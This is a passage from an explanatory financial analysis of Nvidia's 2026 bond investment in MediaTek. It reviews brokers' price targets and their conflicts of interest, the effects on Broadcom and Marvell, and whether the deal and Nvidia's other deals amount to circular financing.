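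The deal reduced the gain that KGI was forecasting for a new buyer, because the share price rose while KGI's target stayed at NT$6,600. That target was 68% above the share price at the 31 August close and 53% above it a day later.

News summaries can encourage the same mistake. 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳點讚蔡力行 內外資全衝聯發科* (2026) mentions Nvidia's resources, then reports that several foreign brokers repeated their buy ratings, with a highest target of about NT$10,000. Those brokers already rated the stock a buy before the news. NT$10,000 is 23 times Goldman's 2028 earnings estimate but 38 times KGI's, so a target that high depends heavily on the earnings forecast behind it.

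To show that the deal raised a target, we need the same broker's targets from shortly before and after it, and the broker's reasons for the change. UBS comes closest to meeting this test. Its *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists a target of NT$6,500 from 22 June, and 三立新聞網's *ASIC題材大爆發！「這大廠」2029年EPS挑戰432元 目標價至7300元* (2026) reports that the bank raised it to NT$7,300 in late September. The reported reasons did not include Nvidia's bond. They were a longer life for Google's current TPU, stronger prospects for v9 and AI chip projects for SpaceX and Tesla.

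Two other American banks published price targets for MediaTek in the autumn. Citi's target was NT$6,800 shortly before MediaTek's results, according to 三立新聞網's *訂單奔2029年！外資點名「這IC大廠」卡位TPU v10大單 目標價至6800元* (2026). Morgan Stanley's was NT$6,188, and MediaTek was its top choice among chip companies, according to 三立新聞網's *拿下Google新TPU專案！「這ASIC三雄之首」旺到2031年 目標價至6188元* (2026).

| Broker | Rating | Target before the deal | Target after the deal | Main reason reported after the deal |
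|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGI | Add | NT$6,600, 31 July | NT$6,600, 1 September | TPU growth |
| UBS | Buy | NT$6,500, 22 June | NT$7,300, late September | TPU growth, SpaceX and Tesla projects |
| Goldman Sachs | Buy | NT$2,200, 5 February | — | — |
| Citi | — | — | NT$6,800, 26 October | Custom AI chips, including a later TPU |
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | — | NT$6,188, 23 November | Another TPU project |

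Goldman's February price target for MediaTek was far below the company's August share price, so the bank had probably raised it before the deal. The difference between the February target and one from September would reflect seven months of other news as well as Nvidia's investment.

Some Taiwanese brokers were more cautious than the foreign banks. One kept a target of NT$5,400 in mid-September and expected custom AI chips to bring in more than half of 2028 revenue, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電2奈米晶片加持！聯發科推天璣9600 Pro 法人目標價破新高* (2026). Another raised its target to NT$6,250 after the October results and forecast 2027 earnings of NT$150.48 a share, according to 三立新聞網's *明年EPS上看150元！「這大廠」受惠AI ASIC商機爆發 目標價至6250元* (2026). That forecast is 22% above KGI's.

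### Brokers' own interests

Banks that publish research often arrange bonds and share sales for the companies they cover, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those companies. Goldman Sachs warns that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered" in its research. KGI discloses that its group may provide services to the companies in its notes and that its staff may hold their securities, but says the analysts and their associates have no financial interest in the shares they recommend.

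UBS discloses that it holds at least 0.5% of MediaTek's shares, or about 8 million shares worth $1.1 billion at the 1 September close. Banks may hold shares to offset trades with clients, so the holding doesn't show that UBS would gain from a higher share price.

The unnamed banks that arranged MediaTek's bond would normally have earned a fee. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup led UMC's bond sale in October, so both compete for this kind of work in Taiwan. Their agreement that MediaTek is a good investment is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from analysts whose firms don't seek such work, though this doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

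### Endorsement, supplies and customers

Many analysts who liked the deal treated it as an endorsement of MediaTek's technology. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reports that industry analysts saw MediaTek as the clearest beneficiary. 吳 argues that Broadcom and Marvell have strong positions in custom chips for the largest cloud companies, and that Nvidia's platform would help MediaTek win these customers.

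Nvidia worked with MediaTek's engineers on the GB10 chip, so it is well placed to judge them. But Nvidia lent money to MediaTek, whereas it bought shares in Marvell, and a lender with a right to repayment needs less confidence in a company than a shareholder does. The loan therefore does not show that Nvidia prefers MediaTek's designs. Google's orders are better evidence of MediaTek's ability in data centres, because Google would suffer directly if the chips failed.

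KGI's claim that the money would secure supplies has more support. *法說關鍵期！短線產能有雜音 法人力挺聯發科目標價5,500* (三立新聞網, 2026) reports that a broker with a price target of NT$5,500 mentioned a shortage of production capacity. Nine days later, MediaTek attributed its strong fourth-quarter forecast partly to better access to capacity, according to *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* (Liu, 2026). The bond may have helped, though MediaTek received the money only in September.

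In *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026), Tsai and finance chief David Ku responded to rumours that the second AI chip was delayed and that EMIB, Intel's method of joining several chips in one package, had poor yields. They said the chip was still on schedule for mass production in the first quarter of 2028. UBS expected the next six to nine months to show whether v9's design and Intel's packaging were on track. A yield problem would undermine the condition KGI attached to its $50 billion forecast, however much cash MediaTek had.

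The evidence that the deal will bring new customers is weaker. Huang did not name the customers he said had committed to NVLink Fusion. Tsai was more guarded, saying that MediaTek was in contact with some customers and was developing the market for some projects jointly with Nvidia, according to 高. Amazon, which plans to use NVLink Fusion, has also agreed to deploy 2 million more Nvidia components, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. This shows that a large cloud company wants the technology, but not that it wants MediaTek to supply it.

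MediaTek expects to start production in 2028 for its second custom AI chip customer, which is still unnamed, according to 박 (2026), *스마트폰 한파 맞은 AP 양강…미디어텍·퀄컴, AI·車로 돌파구*. The reports do not connect the project with NVLink Fusion. Custom chips usually take years to develop, so talks with this customer may well have begun before Nvidia invested.

### Pressure on Broadcom and Marvell

TrendForce cites Investing.com's view that the partnership sets "a higher bar for integration, performance, and speed" for MediaTek's rivals. The same report calls Broadcom and Marvell formidable because large cloud companies want several suppliers.

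If MediaTek meets its target of 20% of an $80 billion market in 2027, other companies will share the remaining $64 billion. They would lose sales only if MediaTek's growth came from projects they would otherwise have won, rather than from growth in the market.

NVLink Fusion gives MediaTek little advantage over Marvell, which also offers it. It could help more against Broadcom, which sells a competing way to connect AI chips. Customers now have another reason to choose MediaTek if they want custom processors in Nvidia's racks, though those avoiding Nvidia's network have a reason to choose Broadcom.

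The larger threat to Broadcom comes from Google. Broadcom has long worked on Google's TPUs, but KGI expects MediaTek to supply half of them from 2028. Broadcom's share would then fall, though its TPU sales could still grow if Google orders enough chips. KGI based its forecast on Google's plans, so it is not evidence that Nvidia's loan will hurt Broadcom.

### Reasons for doubt

At NT$4,315, MediaTek's shares were expensive even on KGI's optimistic forecasts, trading at 60 times expected earnings for 2026 and 35 times for 2027. They looked cheap only on 2028 earnings, which were expected to jump enough to bring the multiple down to 16.

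Brokers had also raised their price targets quickly. In October 2025 KGI advised investors to hold the shares, with a target of NT$1,300. Nine months later its target was five times as high. UBS raised its target from NT$2,250 to NT$6,500 between February and June 2026. MediaTek's prospects had improved, but brokers could also cut their forecasts quickly if a large order is delayed.

Most of those forecasts depend on one customer, Google, which can decide how many TPUs it needs and how to divide the work among its suppliers. If Google moved orders to another supplier, MediaTek would have little other custom AI chip revenue before 2028 to make up for the loss.

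Phones are a more immediate problem. Analysts were already predicting an 11% fall in MediaTek's mobile revenue for 2026. In the third quarter, mobile revenue fell 17% from a year earlier, 박 reports. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 20% that quarter to 254.7 million, the lowest for a third quarter since 2013, according to the research firm Omdia. Qualcomm, MediaTek's main competitor, had reported a 20% fall in phone chip revenue the quarter before, so the weakness was not specific to MediaTek.

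Shivani Parashar, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, considered the phone business a short-term concern and expected other products to diversify MediaTek's revenue. Third-quarter results gave some support for this, with revenue from the division that includes tablet, PC and car chips rising 63%. But if custom AI chips reach two-thirds of sales, as KGI expects, MediaTek will depend less on phones and much more on Google.

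### The forecasts against later results

MediaTek's third-quarter revenue rose 18.3% from a year earlier to NT$168.1 billion, and its net profit rose 10.8% to NT$28.2 billion, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). Revenue was 5% above KGI's September forecasts, and earnings of NT$17.50 a share were 7% above them.

MediaTek also began shipping its first AI chip in September, slightly ahead of its plan to start production in the fourth quarter. Its forecast of $2.5 billion for the fourth quarter alone exceeds both its earlier full-year target and KGI's forecast.

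The outlook for MediaTek's other products was weaker. MediaTek expected total revenue to grow 25% to 32% in the fourth quarter, to between NT$210 billion and NT$222 billion. Citi's forecast of NT$216.9 billion was within that range, but KGI had forecast NT$250.2 billion in September. KGI was close on AI chips, so most of the gap must come from other products. At NT$32.6 to the dollar, the AI chip should bring in about NT$81 billion, leaving NT$129 billion to NT$140 billion from the rest of the company. In the third quarter, the rest of the company brought in NT$168 billion, less any revenue from AI chips sold in September.

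Sean (2026), in *Shipped Chips*, was sceptical of the same results, noting that MediaTek's operations used more cash than they brought in and that AI chips were still in stock. This is a fair warning about relying on reported profit, but it does not contradict the brokers' case, since KGI had expected inventories to more than double during 2026, ahead of the first large deliveries. It would be much more worrying if inventories kept rising in 2027 without matching sales.

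MediaTek's October revenue showed little sign of the expected jump. It was NT$55 billion, 0.7% less than in September, according to 三立新聞網's *蔡力行喊多買自家股票！ 聯發科晶片爆發投顧目標價喊破這價* (2026). The adviser in that report still expected about NT$220 billion for the quarter and raised its price target to NT$5,980. To reach that revenue, MediaTek would need to average NT$82.5 billion in November and December, 50% more than in October.

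Investors had become less confident than the brokers. When Morgan Stanley repeated its positive view on 23 November, MediaTek's shares closed at NT$3,685, below their price before the deal. They would have had to rise 68% to reach the bank's target. The company's November revenue, due by 10 December, will be the first good indication of whether AI chip deliveries are increasing as fast as it forecast.

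## Whether the deal is circular financing

On the day Nvidia announced the loan, Reuters reported that it could add to investors' concerns about circular financing, in which a supplier funds companies that then buy its products or support demand for them.

An example shows why the practice worries investors. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so chips it sells for $1 billion cost it about $250 million. Suppose Nvidia buys $1 billion of shares in a start-up, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $1 billion of revenue and $750 million of gross profit, and it still owns the shares. But its cash has fallen by $250 million, because the start-up paid with Nvidia's own money. If the start-up later fails, Nvidia has to write off the shares, and the whole deal has lost $250 million. Because Nvidia reports the profit before any loss, investors who value it on this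 year's sales may pay too much for it.

### The case against Nvidia

Much of the critics' evidence comes from Nvidia. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), five days before the MediaTek deal, finance chief Colette Kress said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, which develop the most advanced models. She expected labs that use Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business the following year. Gerut (2026) calculates in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that the company's forecast implies revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion that year. A quarter of that is about $175 billion, or 50 times the MediaTek loan.

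Nvidia also gives guarantees, which require it to pay only if the party it backs fails to meet its obligations. Gerut reports a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion, mostly for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will use Nvidia chips. Many critics, Gerut writes, see such deals as creating "dangerous interdependencies".

On the call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said Nvidia's disclosed commitments and guarantees totaled about $500 billion, and asked if that was the total of its investments in other companies. Kress replied that the sum included supply commitments, which Nvidia needs to build its own products. So not all of the $500 billion is money for customers. This figure is also separate from the "over $500 billion" that Nvidia wants six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to help raise for AI infrastructure. That money would come from other investors.

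A serious objection remains after these corrections. Nvidia's investments help labs buy its chips, its guarantees help data centres borrow, and its loan to MediaTek may help cloud companies build chips that use its connections. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales, write down its investments and have to pay on its guarantees all at once. Its earlier revenue would then have been a poor guide to how much customers could afford without its help.

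### Following MediaTek's money

Ehsan (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says the $3.5 Billion MediaTek Deal Is Not Circular*, considers circular financing a real concern when a supplier funds a customer's ability to buy its product. Five questions help to show whether a deal fits that description:

1. Who receives the cash?
2. What will the recipient spend it on?
3. Does any of it return to the supplier as revenue?
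4. Would the customer have bought anyway?
5. Who loses if demand falls?

Nvidia's cash went to MediaTek, which doesn't run large data centres. MediaTek may buy some Nvidia computers for its own engineers, but the coverage doesn't describe it as a major customer.

If KGI is right about MediaTek's spending plans, most of the money will go to parts makers. In his joint interview with Huang, Tsai instead said the proceeds would "make those things happen better and further" and stressed the collaboration with Nvidia, according to Ehsan. Both accounts could be true, but Tsai's has no figures. Nvidia would also pay MediaTek in some joint projects. For example, Nvidia sells the DGX Spark computer, so it probably pays MediaTek for its part of the chip.

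Money is most likely to return to Nvidia through NVLink Fusion. Nvidia earns revenue when it delivers a GPU to a cloud company, but MediaTek has only agreed to offer NVLink Fusion to its customers, and the NVIDIA announcement doesn't commit it to buy anything. Nvidia will probably earn little from the agreement until a cloud company orders a chip that uses the technology, and that money would ultimately come from the cloud company. Some of the loan could return to Nvidia temporarily if MediaTek had to pay it for chiplets before the customer paid for the finished chips.

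Even this probably won't involve much of the loan, because MediaTek is unlikely to sell chips with the new version of NVLink before 2028 and will probably have spent most of the cash with other suppliers by then.

Even if the whole $3.5 billion returned to Nvidia as sales over five years, it would add $700 million a year, or about 0.15% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's pace.

Following the cash is an imperfect test because money is interchangeable. If the loan pays for substrates, MediaTek can use other cash to buy from Nvidia. A better test would compare what MediaTek buys after receiving the loan with what it would have bought without it. Taiwanese companies generally have to report each quarter how they spend bond proceeds. Those reports could confirm KGI's view, but they wouldn't show what MediaTek would have done without the money.

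MediaTek had adopted an earlier version of NVLink Fusion long before the loan, which is some evidence that it would have offered the new version anyway. Amazon also chose the technology, and the coverage mentions no loan from Nvidia to Amazon.

If demand falls, MediaTek will be left with parts it can't use, and Nvidia will lose money only if MediaTek can't repay or Nvidia sells the bonds at a loss. By these tests, the deal is not circular financing in the narrow sense, but it does support possible future demand for Nvidia's connection technology, which raises a weaker version of the same concern.

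The loan may even reduce Nvidia's sales in the short term. Kress expected supply to limit Nvidia's growth until at least January 2028 and said memory prices were still rising. MediaTek also needs memory and advanced packaging, and a company trying to inflate its own sales would have little reason to help a competitor buy scarce parts.

### OpenAI and the Ohio campus

OpenAI illustrates the critics' concern much better because it uses Nvidia's chips on a very large scale. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and, in August 2026, announced that it had secured land, power and buildings at the Ohio campus through SoftBank's energy business. The site will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, and OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity.

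Nvidia puts its potential revenue from its latest systems at about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, filling the first part of the site would bring in

4.25 × $40 billion = $170 billion

Nvidia's guarantee helps get the site built, and the site then needs Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia might have to cover costs it wouldn't otherwise face. The full $108.5 billion exposure equals about five months of Nvidia's profit at the October quarter's pace, compared with five days for the MediaTek loan. Nvidia would probably lose less than the full amount, because it could look for another user for the site.

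Nvidia's investments can pay for only part of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, which would cost $300 billion to $480 billion at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, the range for Nvidia's last two generations. The nearly $50 billion that Nvidia has invested in all the labs together would cover at most a sixth of that. OpenAI has to get the rest from its customers, other investors and lenders, but some of those lenders may be willing to lend only because Nvidia has guaranteed part of the cost.

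Nvidia has a similar arrangement with some neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing. It promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, which makes lenders more willing to fund the project. In return, it takes a share of the rent above a set level. Kress said "we get paid twice", once for the equipment and again from the rent. If tenants don't appear, Nvidia has to pay for capacity it helped to create.

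### Nvidia and Google in Marvell

Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of Marvell shares is closer to the MediaTek deal, because Nvidia earns connection revenue only if Marvell's customers choose NVLink Fusion. The main difference is that Nvidia has no right to get the $2 billion back.

Google's deal with Marvell works in the opposite direction, because Google is the customer and receives shares as it buys. According to Verdict, the companies signed a commercial agreement on 29 July 2026 covering AI chips and related parts for Google's TPU systems. On 18 August, Marvell gave Google a warrant, a right to buy new Marvell shares at a fixed price. SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026) shows that investors welcomed the news.

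Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) gives Google the right to buy up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each until August 2033. About 1.36 million of those shares vest, or become available to buy, over the first year. The other 57.6 million vest in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of qualifying chips that Google buys between 1 August 2026 and 29 January 2033.

To earn every share, Google would have to buy

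240 × $500 million = $120 billion

of chips, or about $18.5 billion a year. This is a ceiling and not an order. The text of Marvell's filing on Webull describes Google's purchases as "discretionary".

The value of the warrant is also easy to get wrong. ICTbusiness' *Marvell Gives Google Right to Buy $12 Billion Stake* puts it at about $12.18 billion if Google exercises it in full. That is what Google would pay for the shares. At a share price of $230, roughly where Marvell traded after the announcement, Google's gain would be

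58.97 million × ($230 − $206.58) ≈ $1.38 billion

Google may not have to pay cash. The warrant includes a formula for cashless exercise, under which Google would give up some of the shares to cover the exercise price. At $230 a share, it would keep about 10% of them, or 6 million shares.

In effect, Google gets a volume discount in the form of shares. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* calculates that each step is worth $5.6 million at a share price of $230, a discount of 1.1% on $500 million of purchases. At Marvell's June high of $329.88, the discount would be 5.9%. Google gains more if its own orders push up Marvell's share price, and Marvell's other shareholders pay for the discount through dilution.

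This gives Google a reason to choose Marvell over another supplier, but Google doesn't need Marvell's help to pay for chips. AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI raises more concern. Futurum reports that OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. OpenAI could sell those shares and use the money to buy more AMD chips, so AMD's shareholders might be funding some of AMD's sales.

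The accounting also differs. When a company gives shares to a customer as a reward for buying, it generally has to deduct their value from its revenue. The definition of qualifying revenue in Marvell's warrant allows for such a deduction. When Nvidia buys shares in a lab at a fair price, it generally deducts nothing from the chip sales that follow. Investors therefore have to look beyond Nvidia's revenue to see how much support its customers receive.

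The table applies the test to all four deals.

| Deal | Form and date | Does money return to the supplier as revenue? | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and MediaTek | $3.5 billion loan, August 2026 | Probably little, and not before 2028 | MediaTek first, then Nvidia if MediaTek can't repay |
| Nvidia and Marvell | $2 billion of shares, earlier in 2026 | Only if Marvell's customers use Nvidia's technology | Marvell's shareholders, including Nvidia |
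| Nvidia and OpenAI in Ohio | Most of $108.5 billion in guarantees, August 2026 | Yes, because the site will use only Nvidia's systems | Nvidia, if it has to pay on the guarantee |
| Google and Marvell | Warrant for 59 million shares, August 2026 | Google's own money pays for the chips | Marvell loses orders and Google earns fewer shares |

Alphabet's purchase of MediaTek bonds resembles none of these. It helps a supplier buy parts for chips that Google wants, which may secure Google's supply but doesn't create sales for Google.

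### Nvidia's defence

Kress disputed the charge in August, arguing that the labs have proven technology and rapidly growing use, and that a shortage of computing power limits their growth. She added that Nvidia's investments were a small fraction of its expected free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody wants what the labs sell, but a weaker one to the question of who pays for the chips. Kress also said the labs were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", meaning they couldn't finance computing on this scale by themselves. The labs' users may eventually pay for it, but some of the purchases currently depend on Nvidia's support.

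Her estimate that supported labs will provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the size of the problem. She said the remaining computing would go to customers that have investment-grade credit ratings, which indicate a low risk of default, or have backers with such ratings. Nvidia is funding less than a quarter of its business, since the labs it supports also buy some chips without its help. Even so, losing much of the labs' business would badly hurt Nvidia's growth.

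Finally, Nvidia argues that it can move its equipment to other customers if a lab runs into trouble. That would work if one lab lost business to another, but much less well if demand for AI fell everywhere, because other customers would have spare capacity too. Critics worry most about this general fall in demand, which Nvidia doesn't address in its reply.

Huang defended the MediaTek deal separately on Bloomberg television on 1 September. TechCentral's *'This is not circular'* (2026) describes the loan as Nvidia's biggest investment outside America. Huang rejected the charge of circular financing because "they do their own business and we do our own business", and he called MediaTek incredibly profitable. MediaTek's profits support his case because they mean it could have borrowed elsewhere. But having separate businesses proves little, since OpenAI and Nvidia also have separate businesses.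 A stronger defence is that MediaTek is likely to spend most of the money with other companies.

Ehsan accepts that the deal is not a way to buy revenue. He thinks Nvidia is trying to secure a long-term position in markets where its GPUs do less well, partly because Huang said the partnership will last a decade. The bond lasts only five years, so it can't secure that position alone. Still, Ehsan's explanation fits the evidence better than the charge of circular financing. It also raises a different concern for Nvidia's shareholders, that the company is funding a competitor. Arya asked Kress and Huang about the same problem at OpenAI, which is designing a chip called Jalapeño. Huang replied that such chips often serve one purpose or one cloud, while customers can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of AI work and in any cloud.

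In November 2026, news outlets reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Huang also resigned that month but was returning as chief executive by 24 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal could not determine exactly what the inquiry covers, so it is not evidence that Nvidia misreported its investments or that regulators object to the MediaTek loan.
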